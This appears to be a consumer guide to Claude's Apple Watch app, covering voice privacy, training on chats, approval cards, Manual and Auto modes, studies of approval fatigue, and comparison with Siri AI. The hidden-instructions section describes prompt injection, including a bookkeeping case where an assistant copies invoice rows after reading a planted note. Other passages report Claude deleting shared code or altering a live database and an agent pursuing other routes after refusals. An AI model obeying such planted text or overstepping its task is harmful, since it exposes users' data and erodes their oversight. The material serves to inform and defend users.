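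Claude also has a memory, which carries facts from one chat into later ones. Since August 2026, Anthropic has kept health topics out of memory unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. If someone talks about a diagnosis on the watch, it will still be in that chat's transcript.

### What happens to the recording

Anthropic saves the transcript of a voice conversation in the chat history, but it is less clear about the sound itself.

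In *What personal data is collected when using dictation*, Anthropic says it deletes dictation recordings after converting them to text and doesn't use people's voices to train its models. This covers the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic makes the same promises to commercial customers on a separate page.

Voice mode also has to turn speech into text, so Anthropic may well treat the audio the same way. But its voice mode help page mentions only that it saves text transcripts, and doesn't say how long it keeps the audio. Anyone comfortable with a saved transcript but not a saved recording doesn't yet have a clear promise to rely on.

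Users can delete the transcript by deleting the chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat on a consumer plan disappears from the history immediately and from the company's storage systems within 30 days.

### Outside speech companies

When voice mode was new, Anthropic used ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, for at least some of the speech. *Using voice mode on Claude Mobile Apps* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from May 29, 2025, in which Anthropic added ElevenLabs for the mobile apps of Claude for Work, Anthropic's plans for organizations.

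ElevenLabs was still on Anthropic's list of outside data processors on July 21, 2026, according to a copy archived by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas (2026). It was again listed for text to speech, and only for Claude for Work. That date is two days before Anthropic's big update to voice mode and more than four months before the watch app, so the list doesn't establish who produces Claude's voice on the watch today.

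Text to speech turns Claude's written answer into sound. A company that provides only this service needs the text of the answer but not the user's voice. The text can still contain private information, for example when Claude reads out a summary of the user's email.

The July list included no company for turning the user's speech into text. It also included no speech company for the Free, Pro and Max plans, although it did include other companies that handle data from those plans, such as identity-checking services. Anthropic may produce the speech for these plans itself, but it hasn't explained how.

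### Training on what people say

Under the privacy policy in force since July 8, 2026, which ConductAtlas also archived, Anthropic may train its models on the text of conversations from people on consumer plans unless they opt out in their account settings. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* lists the plans the policy covers as Free, Pro and Max. Ultra, the other individual plan, presumably has the same terms.

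After a user opts out, Anthropic still uses conversations that its systems flag for safety review and material that users report, for instance through the feedback buttons. Rating a single answer can lead Anthropic to store the whole conversation, so someone who gives a thumbs-down to an answer about rent may also be sending the salaries they mentioned earlier.

Allowing training also affects how long Anthropic keeps the data. AINews' *Anthropic Privacy Update* reported in 2025 that the company would keep users' data for up to five years if they agreed, but would not use deleted conversations in future training.

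The training rules are less clear for information from connected tools. As of October 2025, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excluded raw content from these tools unless it was copied into the conversation. The July 2026 policy counts data that Claude retrieves from other services as part of the user's input, which can be used for training. The older exclusion may still apply, but it might not cover Claude's spoken summary of an email, since the summary is part of the conversation. People who connect a work inbox or medical calendar to a personal account have a good reason to opt out of training.

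Anthropic doesn't train on data from its commercial plans by default, according to the phone company Cape (2026), though an organization can choose to allow it. Employees can ask whoever manages their company's Claude account whether the company allows training.

Incognito chats would suit a sensitive conversation because Anthropic doesn't train on them, even if the user has allowed training on other chats. But Anthropic's watch guide mentions only new sessions and recent chats, so someone who wants an incognito chat may need to use another device.

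### Talking in public

None of these settings stops people nearby from hearing what the user and Claude say to each other on the watch. Typing on a phone is more private because the user can tilt the screen away.

The user can leave private details out of what they say aloud. In the chat about the two job offers, Claude already has the salaries from that morning, so the user can ask on a train, "Does the first one still come out ahead?" and other passengers will learn almost nothing. Claude's answer is the bigger risk because it might include both figures. The user can ask for an answer without names or numbers, turn down the volume, or wear Bluetooth headphones connected to the watch. Headphones hide only Claude's side of the conversation, so typing on the phone is better when the question itself is private.

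Claude may also pick up other people's speech. In hands-free mode it listens continuously, and Anthropic advises using this mode where Claude can detect only one voice. If a colleague, who may not know that the watch is listening, starts talking about their medical leave, some of those words could end up in the transcript as if the user had said them. If the user has allowed their chats to be used for training, the colleague's words could be included.

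Push-to-talk would reduce this risk, but the watch doesn't have it, so users have to remember to mute the microphone when someone else starts to speak.

Anthropic's privacy policy makes users responsible for having the right to share what they give Claude. In practice, that means telling people nearby before starting a conversation they might become part of. If Claude picks up something private, the user can delete the chat, but this also deletes everything else in it, so it is better to start a new session before talking around other people than to continue a long chat the user wants to keep.

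## How does approving an action from the wrist work?

Suppose a user asks Claude on the watch to tell the design team in Slack that the 2 p.m. review has moved to 3. Claude writes the message and prepares to send it. If sending it requires the user's permission, an approval card appears, and nothing goes to Slack until the user answers.

According to Anthropic's watch guide, the user can open the request with the card's "Show details" button. The user can answer "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Decline".

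Anthropic hasn't listed what the details include. The details presumably show what Claude is about to send, which for a Slack message would be the channel and the text. It is less clear how a long email fits on the small screen, or whether the buttons work before the user opens the details.

If the details don't show who will get a message and what it says, the safest choice is to decline, open the same chat on the phone and ask again there. Asking Claude to read the message aloud is quicker but less reliable, because Claude's account of the request could differ from the request itself.

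The user can decline an action and still continue the task. If Claude picked the company-wide channel instead of the designers' channel, the user can decline, name the right channel and wait for a new card.

It is also unclear whether a card can appear on the watch when the Claude app is closed, which matters for long tasks that someone starts on a laptop and leaves running. Anthropic doesn't mention notifications on the watch, so users may not be alerted when Claude has a question. They can probably open the task's chat on the watch and answer there, because voice mode in the new combined chats works even while Claude is busy with a task.

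### How far each choice reaches

| Choice | What it covers | Where the card offers it |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow once" (one-time approval) | This request | Connected tools, location, calendar and reminders |
| "Always allow" (standing approval) | This request and later ones, everywhere the person uses Claude | Connected tools only |
| "Decline" | This request | Connected tools, location, calendar and reminders |

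For location, calendar and reminders, the lasting choice is in the iPhone app's settings.

A standing approval applies to the whole account. As GeekRadar points out, a tap on the watch can affect the next request on a laptop. An approval given on a laptop should also carry over to the watch. Someone who chose "Always allow" for Slack on a computer months ago may never see an approval card for Slack on the watch, and may wrongly conclude that the watch app sends messages without permission.

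A standing approval can also cover more than the user intended. A service like Slack usually offers Claude several functions, such as searching messages, reading a channel and posting. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says each function has its own permission setting, and "Always allow" can apply to one function or a group of them. Anthropic describes no way to limit the permission to certain recipients or kinds of message. So a user who taps "Always allow" for the note about the review is probably also allowing Claude to post any text, without showing a card, in any other channel it can reach.

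Standing approvals in Anthropic's browser extension are narrower. They cover one website, and Claude still asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The watch guide mentions no such exceptions for connected tools.

To revoke a standing approval, the user can go to Customize > Connectors on the web or in the desktop app, select the service, open the Permissions tab and change the setting for that function. Anthropic gives these steps only for the web and desktop, so someone who grants a standing approval by mistake on the watch may have to wait until they reach a computer. "Allow once" is the better choice when in doubt, since at worst the user will see another card later.

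The same tab has a stricter setting, "Always ask", which Anthropic is gradually adding to the paid plans. With it, Claude should ask before every use of a function, such as sending email, regardless of the chat's other settings. But choosing "Always allow" in a chat or on the phone overrides it. The same is presumably true on the watch, where a careless tap could then cancel a protection the user had set up.

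Employers can limit the use of "Always allow". On Team and Enterprise plans, Cowork by default ignores that choice for functions that can change something, so members have to approve them again in each task, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this rule also covers chats on the watch. If it does, an employee could tap "Always allow" and still get an approval card in the next task.

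### Answering aloud

In English, Claude may also ask for permission aloud, and the user can answer "yes" or "no", which helps if they are carrying groceries or wearing gloves. Spoken approval works only for connected tools. The user has to tap a button to let Claude read their location, calendar or reminders, and tapping seems to be required for every request in a French or Japanese conversation.

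Anthropic doesn't specify how long approval by a spoken "yes" lasts. It most likely covers one request, since the user can give only two spoken replies, while the card has three buttons. Anyone who wants to be certain can tap "Allow once" instead.

A spoken question is quick to answer but may leave out details. For example, a user who hears "Should I send the message to the design team?" can't tell whether the message gives the right time. The user can open the details before answering, but that is less convenient.

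Claude could also treat a "yes" meant for someone else as approval. If Claude asks for permission to send a message and a barista then asks "Anything else?", the user's "yes" to the barista could approve the message. No one has reported this on the watch, and Claude may be good at telling the two apart, but tapping the card avoids the problem in a busy place.

### Manual and Auto

Whether a card appears depends partly on the chat's setting. In Manual, Claude asks the user before acting. In Auto, an automated check reviews many actions instead, so the user sees far fewer cards.

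Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes how the check works in the browser. Before Claude takes a consequential step, such as sending a message, the check compares the step with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If the check keeps blocking it, Claude goes back to asking about each step. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

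The chat's setting works together with the permission for each function. These are Anthropic's rules for Cowork, which probably also apply to the combined chats that users can open on the watch:

| Permission for the function | In Manual | In Auto |
|---|---|---|
| "Needs approval" | Claude asks the user | Runs unless the automated check flags it |
| "Always allow" | Runs without asking | Runs without asking, usually without the automated check |
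| "Always ask" | Claude asks the user | Claude asks the user |
| "Blocked" | Claude can't use it | Claude can't use it |

In Manual, a standing approval means the user no longer reviews the action. In Auto, an automated check already does most of the reviewing, and a standing approval usually removes that check. But if the outside service labels a function as destructive, such as one that deletes data, either the check still runs or Claude asks first.

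"Always allow" has little benefit for someone who uses Auto, because they already see few cards and the setting removes the check. A user who taps "Always allow" in a Manual chat to stop the interruptions also switches off the check for that function in their Auto chats.

A card in an Auto chat deserves more attention than one in Manual, where most cards are routine. In Auto, a card often means that the check flagged something and Claude found no other way forward, although it can also appear because the user chose "Always ask". "Always allow" is a particularly bad answer to a flagged request, because the next one like it could run without review.

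### Do chats on the watch start in Auto?

Anthropic has changed the default several times in a few months. When it expanded voice mode in July 2026, it wrote that Claude would ask before using a connected tool. When the combined chats arrived in September, users could choose Auto or Manual for each conversation, and Manual was the default, according to *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026).

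That default soon changed. In an October 22 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps would start in Auto on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Anthropic has since added the Ultra plan, and the change is still rolling out in stages. Enterprise chats still start in Manual, except in the browser's side panel.

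According to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, the combined chats became the default for the Team plan on December 1, the day the watch app came out, unless an owner had chosen to keep them off. Owners can also remove Auto from their members' choices or have new chats start in Manual.

Anthropic hasn't said whether a chat begun on the watch starts in Auto, and "most Claude apps" may or may not include the watch. The watch guide says some actions can run without approval in Auto chats, so these chats work on the watch, but they might all have started on another device. The guide lists no control for switching between Auto and Manual on the watch.

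Choosing Manual elsewhere may not help, because Anthropic saves that choice separately for each browser or app, and it's unclear whether the watch app uses the iPhone app's setting. Until Anthropic clarifies this, people on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team should assume that a new chat on the watch could be in Auto. Free users will probably keep seeing cards, because Anthropic doesn't list their plan among those that get Auto by default.

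Users with the combined chats can check which setting a watch chat uses by starting one on the watch, opening it on the phone and looking at the message box. To get Manual, they can start the chat on the phone, choose Manual there and then open it from the recent chats on the watch. This should work because the setting belongs to the conversation.

### The rollout demonstration, step by step

Keverenge describes the rollout of a new app version in Anthropic's demonstration video. This example shows how much can depend on these settings. Suppose the app has a million users and the team's launch channel has 40 members.

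| Step | What changes | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the rollout | Nothing | There is nothing to undo |
| Raise it from 10% to 25% | The number of people offered the new version goes from 100,000 to 250,000 | Partly |
| Notify the launch channel | 40 colleagues can read the message | Partly |

The second step offers the new version to 150,000 more people, whose phones update at different times. Suppose 20,000 of them have installed it after an hour, when the team discovers that it deletes saved drafts. Stopping the rollout protects the other 130,000, but it normally doesn't remove the new version from the first 20,000 phones. Their owners have to wait for a repaired version, and their drafts may be gone for good.

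Some developers instead ship a new feature switched off, then turn it on remotely for a share of users. They could turn it off again for everyone within minutes, but this wouldn't bring back the drafts either.

The user can usually delete or correct the message to the team, but a colleague who has read it may already have told customers that the new version is coming.

With one-time approvals in Manual, the user would probably see three cards, one for each step. The second is the most useful, because by then the user has heard the result of the first step. If Claude reports that crashes have doubled since the rollout began, the user can decline the increase. The third card then needs a careful look too, since Claude may have written the message assuming the rollout would go to 25%.

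With standing approvals for all three functions, the user would see no cards. They would ask for the change and then hear Claude report that it was done, unless they interrupted Claude in time to stop it. If the chat were in Auto, the actions would usually skip the automated check as well.

In Auto without standing approvals, the user would normally see no cards either, but the check would review the actions. If the user asked for 25% and Claude tried to release the new version to everyone, the check should block it because that isn't what the user asked for. If Claude tried to set 25%, the check would probably allow it, even if the crash figures were bad enough that the user would have changed their mind.

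In Auto, the user can keep that decision by splitting the request. They can first say, "Check the rollout and tell me about any crashes, but don't change anything yet," and then decide whether to ask for the increase. Claude will usually follow that instruction, but this is less reliable than an approval card.

Claude can mishear a spoken request, and the automated check may not catch the error. Suppose the user asks for 15% on a noisy street and Claude hears 50%. The new version would go out to 500,000 people instead of 150,000. The check compares the action with the user's request, but if it relies on the transcript, it will find 50% in both and report no mismatch. Only the user knows which number they meant, and a card showing the number would give them a chance to notice the error. A spoken question would too, though the user could mishear "fifty" as "fifteen".

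Anthropic recommends that people using Claude for programming personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even in Auto. Raising a rollout by 150,000 people is arguably such a change. Anthropic gives similar advice for Cowork tasks that involve money, important files or messages in the user's name, and suggests considering Manual for those tasks.

The user can treat the three steps differently. They could choose "Always allow" for checking the rollout, which changes nothing, and, if their account has it, "Always ask" for raising the rollout and for posting to the team. Claude could then answer "How is the rollout going?" without a card, and would ask before each of the other two steps in both Manual and Auto. This works best if the service has separate functions for checking and changing the rollout. If a single function does both, "Always ask" is the safer setting, though the user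 will then get a card every time they ask about the rollout.

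## Do people check what they approve?

Much of the evidence on how people answer an AI model's permission requests comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, edits files and runs commands, and in Manual mode it asks the user for permission before many of these steps. Users approve 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure dates from March 2026, when Anthropic launched Auto mode for programmers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

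In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude's individual permission requests. When Claude proposed a plan for a whole task, users rejected 39% of the plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve individual requests by reflex. This is called approval fatigue, and it happens when people see so many permission requests that they stop reading them.

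Anthropic didn't say how many users or what period these rates cover, so the rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have made fewer requests that should have been denied.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Suppose Claude makes 100 requests, of which 98 are harmless and two are harmful. Three users each approve 97 of them:

| | Harmless requests declined | Harmful requests declined | Approval rate |
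|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 1 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 97% |
| Second user | 2 of 98 | 1 of 2 | 97% |
| Third user | 3 of 98 | 0 of 2 | 97% |

The first and third users have the same approval rate, even though the first declined every harmful request and the third declined none of them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful and count how many of those each user declined. The researcher also has to count the harmless requests each user declined, because a user could stop every harmful request by declining everything.

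To show that fatigue is the cause, a study must also compare how people handle the same kind of request early and late in a session. If someone misses harmful requests from the first one, fatigue isn't the reason. They may not recognize the danger, or they may not be reading the requests.

The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, and doing so wastes little work because Claude hasn't started. A plan also contains more to object to. If users objected to 3% of individual steps, each independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.39). Real plans won't fit these assumptions exactly, but a gap this large could arise even if people read plans and single requests equally carefully. Rejecting a bad plan also prevents some of the single requests that the user would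 have declined later.

### Tests with planted requests

Anthropic has also measured directly how often people catch a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a programming study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

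Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, declined the dangerous command. The automated check used in Auto blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that they declined.

The results suggest fatigue. Testers declined about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure, though, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. The drop may also be partly due to who was in the late group, since people who click quickly get through more requests and could make up more of it.

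The testers also had less reason to be careful than a programmer who could lose a week of work, because the code wasn't theirs and approving the command did no damage. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome too, since it published the results to explain why it was making Auto the default.

It also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in Auto. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the setting themselves, and some may have chosen Manual for riskier work.

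People who use the watch app will mostly see requests about messages and files, not programming commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied a group closer to them, 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and purchases. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

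Thirty-four participants had to answer a request for every action the assistant wanted to take. They spent about eight seconds on each request and did distinguish necessary actions from unnecessary ones, approving 94% of the former but only 40% (96 of 238) of the latter. They were strictest about the action with the most obvious risk, posting publicly that they were traveling, which only seven of the 34 allowed. Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't require but many people might welcome.

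Yan's results also show that the 93% approval rate is weak evidence about whether people check what they approve. If people with the same habits saw 98 necessary actions and two unnecessary ones, they would approve about 92 of the necessary actions and, on average, 0.8 of the unnecessary ones. They would approve 93% of all actions while blocking more than half of the unnecessary ones.

However, habits might change when bad requests are that rare. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 to 2013 on older kinds of warnings. Few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The same research found that a warning's design makes a large difference to whether people ignore it.

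### Does asking less often help?

Yan's study offers some evidence that fatigue is not the main problem, because people who saw fewer requests did not seem more careful with each one. For 44 participants, an automated review approved eight of the necessary actions, leaving 10 requests instead of 18. These participants approved 46% of the unnecessary actions, slightly more than the people who had to answer every request.

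The remaining 35 participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They then saw an average of about 11 requests and approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of unnecessary activity they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for the people who answered every request.

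The study can't establish why. This group saw only the requests that their own rules sent back to them, and a session of about 11 minutes is probably too short to cause much fatigue. But fewer interruptions didn't by themselves make anyone stricter.

The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. "Ask" postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be in a hurry, so this middle option is less cautious than it looks. Claude's "Always ask" setting has the same weakness, since it guarantees that a card will appear but not that the person will consider it carefully.

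People may also approve a request because they want the work to continue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, lists this, along with habit and fatigue, as a reason people keep approving requests without trusting the agent more. When one person in the study refused several requests, the agent kept trying other ways to do the task. A watch user who wants Claude to drop a task may therefore need to tell it so, as well as tapping "Decline".

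### Hidden instructions

Some harmful requests begin with text that the user never saw. When Claude reads an email, it receives both the email and the user's request as text. It should treat the email as information, but it can mistake a sentence in it for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by planting an instruction in the email, perhaps in white letters on a white background. This is called prompt injection, and it also works through documents, web pages and results from connected tools.

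Hossain and colleagues give an example from bookkeeping:

1. The user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals.
2. The assistant reads a note from a supplier that contains a planted instruction.
3. Following it, the assistant copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The assistant asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

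The last request looks fine because the user expects the auditor to get a file and the recipient is correct. The problem is the file's contents, which a short card may not show. Even if the watch could open the file, few people would look through hundreds of rows on their wrist. Asking Claude what the file contains may not help, because the answer would come from the same model that followed the planted instruction.

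A cruder attack, such as an instruction to send the file to a stranger, would be easier to catch, provided the card showed the recipient's address and the user read it.

To find out what people need to see, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. They divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, each with a different version of the approval screen:

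| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

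In the last version, the screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It also showed the user's original words, "summary totals only".

More information clearly helped, but decisions took about twice as long as with a short description. It is less certain that the last version was better than the log. With only 20 people in each group, the true difference could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with the last version to four points more. For violations that depended on a connection across several steps, the two versions did equally badly, each with seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

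Half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which probably made them more suspicious than people usually are. Successful attacks on Claude appear to be much rarer. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions on recent Claude models, 10 times each. No attempt succeeded in Auto, and on average 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without permission requests or other added safeguards. The company had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attackers who adapt to the newer models might do better.

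Because bad messages are rare, a user who has approved 500 ordinary messages has had no practice in spotting a bad one and has little reason to expect the next to be bad.

Unwanted requests can also arise without an attacker. Anthropic describes cases from its own offices in which Claude deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, or tried to change a live database. It attributes these to the model being too eager to help. A card can stop such mistakes too, but only if the user notices that the action goes further than the request.

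### Feeling careful and being careful

People are bad at judging how well they have checked. In Yan's study, participants in all three groups felt in control, including those in the group that blocked the least.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed the same problem more closely. They gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants had been told that the tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

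The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the hidden error than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but better programmers found more errors.

An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a task with a hidden error came right after one where the tests had visibly failed, participants fixed the error in 12 of 24 cases. When a task without errors came in between, they fixed the hidden error in only 1 of 11. These samples are small, but a user who has just caught Claude posting to the wrong channel may similarly check the next card carefully and relax again soon after.

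Checking finished code takes far longer than checking a message, so these rates don't carry over to the watch, but the attitude behind them may. In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard about people who approved commands without examining them, and one who stopped checking once the AI had proved reliable.

Claude can also influence a decision before any card appears. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts spent about an hour on a statistical problem with Claude Code. They had to estimate what an advisory program for farms achieved and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four choices of method, and for each one Claude was randomly assigned to argue for one of two defensible options.

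In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), the analysts sided with Claude 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, but only 15% mentioned Claude. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than Claude's.

Neither option was wrong, so the trial doesn't measure missed errors. The researchers had also instructed Claude to take a side, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which makes the result less surprising.

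Similarly, a watch user might ask Claude to find a new time for the design team's review, and Claude might propose 3 p.m. The user could check every word on the approval card and find it correct without considering whether the review should wait until tomorrow. KIberblick suggests settling on a preference before asking the AI. On a watch, that takes one more sentence, such as "I'd rather do it tomorrow, unless someone is away."

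### Approving while walking

None of these experiments tested approvals on a watch, and all of them predate Anthropic's watch app, so any claim about how using a watch affects checking is an inference.

The best argument for approving actions on the watch is that people might otherwise not review them. Those who don't want a task to wait for their answer can grant broad permission in advance, and many programmers already do. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

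*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request had shown a technical command instead of what it would do to the files. Standing approvals are a milder way of letting an agent act without asking. They reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts the agent to do, according to Wang, Li and Tian (2026) in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

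*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that users of commercial agents often must either answer repeated requests or hand the decisions to an automated reviewer they may have little control over. A watch makes answering repeated requests easier, since glancing at the wrist takes less effort than getting out a phone.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But supervision also narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen, and they noticed less of the rest of the page. A watch might narrow their attention further because it shows only the agent's request.

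The main argument against approving actions on a watch is that people may not have time to read the request. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the most effective screen took a median of 33 seconds to decide. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough for about 130 words, which would probably take up several screens on a watch. Someone crossing a street can't spare half a minute the way someone at a desk can, and "Allow once" is one tap away. If the same request had gone to a phone, the user might have left the phone in a pocket until they sat down and could read it properly.

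Whether the watch makes people safer therefore depends on what it replaces. Suppose a user receives 20 harmful requests and would stop 12 of them at a desk, about the rate in Yan's study, but only six on a walk. The figure for the walk is invented, because nobody yet knows the real one. With these numbers, six more harmful requests would go through if the watch replaced careful review at the desk, and six fewer if it replaced a standing approval, under which the user would have stopped none. Researchers could measure the real effect by giving some people a watch and others a phone, having half of each group walk, and planting a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones.

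Until then, the type of request is a reasonable guide. If Claude wants to tell the design team that the review has moved to 3 p.m., the user already knows the right time and channel, and can check both in a few seconds if the card shows them. The user can't judge the file for the auditor without opening it, so that request can wait for a larger screen.

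## How does it compare with other assistants on a watch?

Every Apple Watch comes with Siri, Apple's assistant. Since November 9, 2026, owners have also been able to install Muse, an AI agent from Meta. Google's Gemini runs on Android watches. On the day Claude's watch app came out, iMagazine reported that OpenAI had no native watch app for ChatGPT.

Siri AI is the version of Siri closest to Claude. It arrived with watchOS 27, and Apple still labels it a beta. It can hold a conversation, answer open questions and look things up in the user's notes and apps.

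These are the main choices for someone with an Apple Watch:

| | Claude | Siri AI | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | App icon or watch-face shortcut | By voice, or from the Siri app | App icon or watch-face shortcut |
| Without the phone nearby | Works on Wi-Fi or cellular | Didn't work in July's test version | Unclear on Apple Watch; needs the phone on Android watches |
| Chats from other devices | Opens recent chats | Opens conversations from the Siri app | Unclear |
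| What it can read | Location, calendar, reminders and connected tools | Personal information in notes, contacts and other apps | Linked accounts, such as email |
| What it can do elsewhere | Act in connected tools, such as Slack | Act in apps, such as playing a song | Handle email, meetings, bills and bookings |
| How it asks permission | Approval card, or aloud in English | Unclear | The user can approve tasks on Android watches; unclear on Apple Watch |
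| Price | Included in every plan, even Free | Included in watchOS 27, possibly with usage limits | Has a free tier |

### Claude and Siri AI on the same errands

Siri AI is better at small jobs in Apple's own apps. A reader commenting on MacRumors' *Siri AI Comes to Apple Watch in watchOS 27 Beta 3* (2026) described asking the watch for a healthier ice cream recipe. Siri AI suggested one, added the ingredients to a grocery list in Reminders and saved the recipe in Notes, while the phone was several rooms away. Claude on the watch could suggest a recipe too, but it can't add anything to Reminders, so the user would have to finish the job on the phone.

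Siri AI can also find personal details that Claude may be unable to reach. Apple's examples are a driver's license number and the door code for a vacation rental. Claude could find the door code if it were in a connected Gmail account or a calendar event, but not if the user had typed it into Apple's Notes.

Claude is better suited to work that spans outside services, such as checking an app's rollout and then telling the team. Apple's examples for Siri AI are simpler: sharing flight details with family, playing a song that a trainer recommended, or setting a new exercise goal. How much Siri AI can do in a service like Slack probably depends on what Slack's app makes available to it.

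Claude is also more convenient for a long conversation because it listens again after each answer, while Apple tells users to activate Siri again before a follow-up question. This makes no difference for a single question.

Claude and Siri AI both let the user start a conversation on one device and continue it on another, but only within their own apps. If someone begins a chat about a job offer with Claude on a laptop, Siri AI can't open it. For people who already have months of chats in one assistant, this limit may matter more than any difference in features.

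### Older watches, other languages and distant phones

Claude works for many people who can't use Siri AI. Siri AI requires a watch that can run watchOS 27, paired with an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a later model. Someone with a Series 8 and an iPhone 14 can install Claude but can't use Siri AI.

Siri AI is also starting in English only, and its initial release on iPhones and watches excludes the EU, according to Apple's guide. A German speaker in Berlin can talk to Claude on the watch in German, but can't count on having Siri AI there in any language. iMagazine considers Claude far more flexible than the Siri available in Poland, though its readers may have to speak to Claude in a language other than Polish.

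According to MacRumors, the July test version of Siri AI relied on a nearby iPhone to process requests. Apple may have changed this before the final release, since its current guide requires a paired iPhone but doesn't say whether it must be nearby. Until that is clear, Claude is the safer choice for a run with a cellular watch and the phone at home.

This dependence on the phone annoyed some MacRumors readers. In the most popular comment, a reader complained that Apple had dropped so many watches for a feature that still ran on the iPhone. TechRadar asked Apple's watchOS team about the five excluded models in *It's the most convenient way to interact with Siri*. Claude runs on all five, which suggests that they are powerful enough for an assistant that does its processing elsewhere. But watchOS 27 contains much more than Siri AI, so this doesn't prove that Apple could easily have supported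 them.

eWeek's *Siri AI Lands in the watchOS 27 Public Beta* notes that Siri AI has no separate subscription and that watchOS 27 is a free update. Apple warns that usage limits may apply. In November, MacRumors reported that Apple still planned to charge for extra use of some AI features, which may include Siri on the watch.

### What Apple keeps for its own assistant

Siri is easier to start than any third-party app. Users can call it by voice, and in watchOS 27 the Siri app is at the center of the app screen. According to Apple's *watchOS apps*, users open third-party apps directly, from a notification, or from a complication, which is a small shortcut on the watch face.

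Someone with full hands can probably get around this by asking Siri to open Claude. The5krunner says Claude's icon opens voice mode, and iMagazine likewise reports that the app starts listening right away. If so, the user could start a conversation with Claude without touching the watch.

Siri AI also has wider access to what is on the user's devices. A planned feature, Call Context, can show relevant information while the user is on the phone with a business, such as the confirmation code from an email during a call to an airline. The system must detect the call and search another app's content without being asked, which would be hard for an assistant that the user has to open first.

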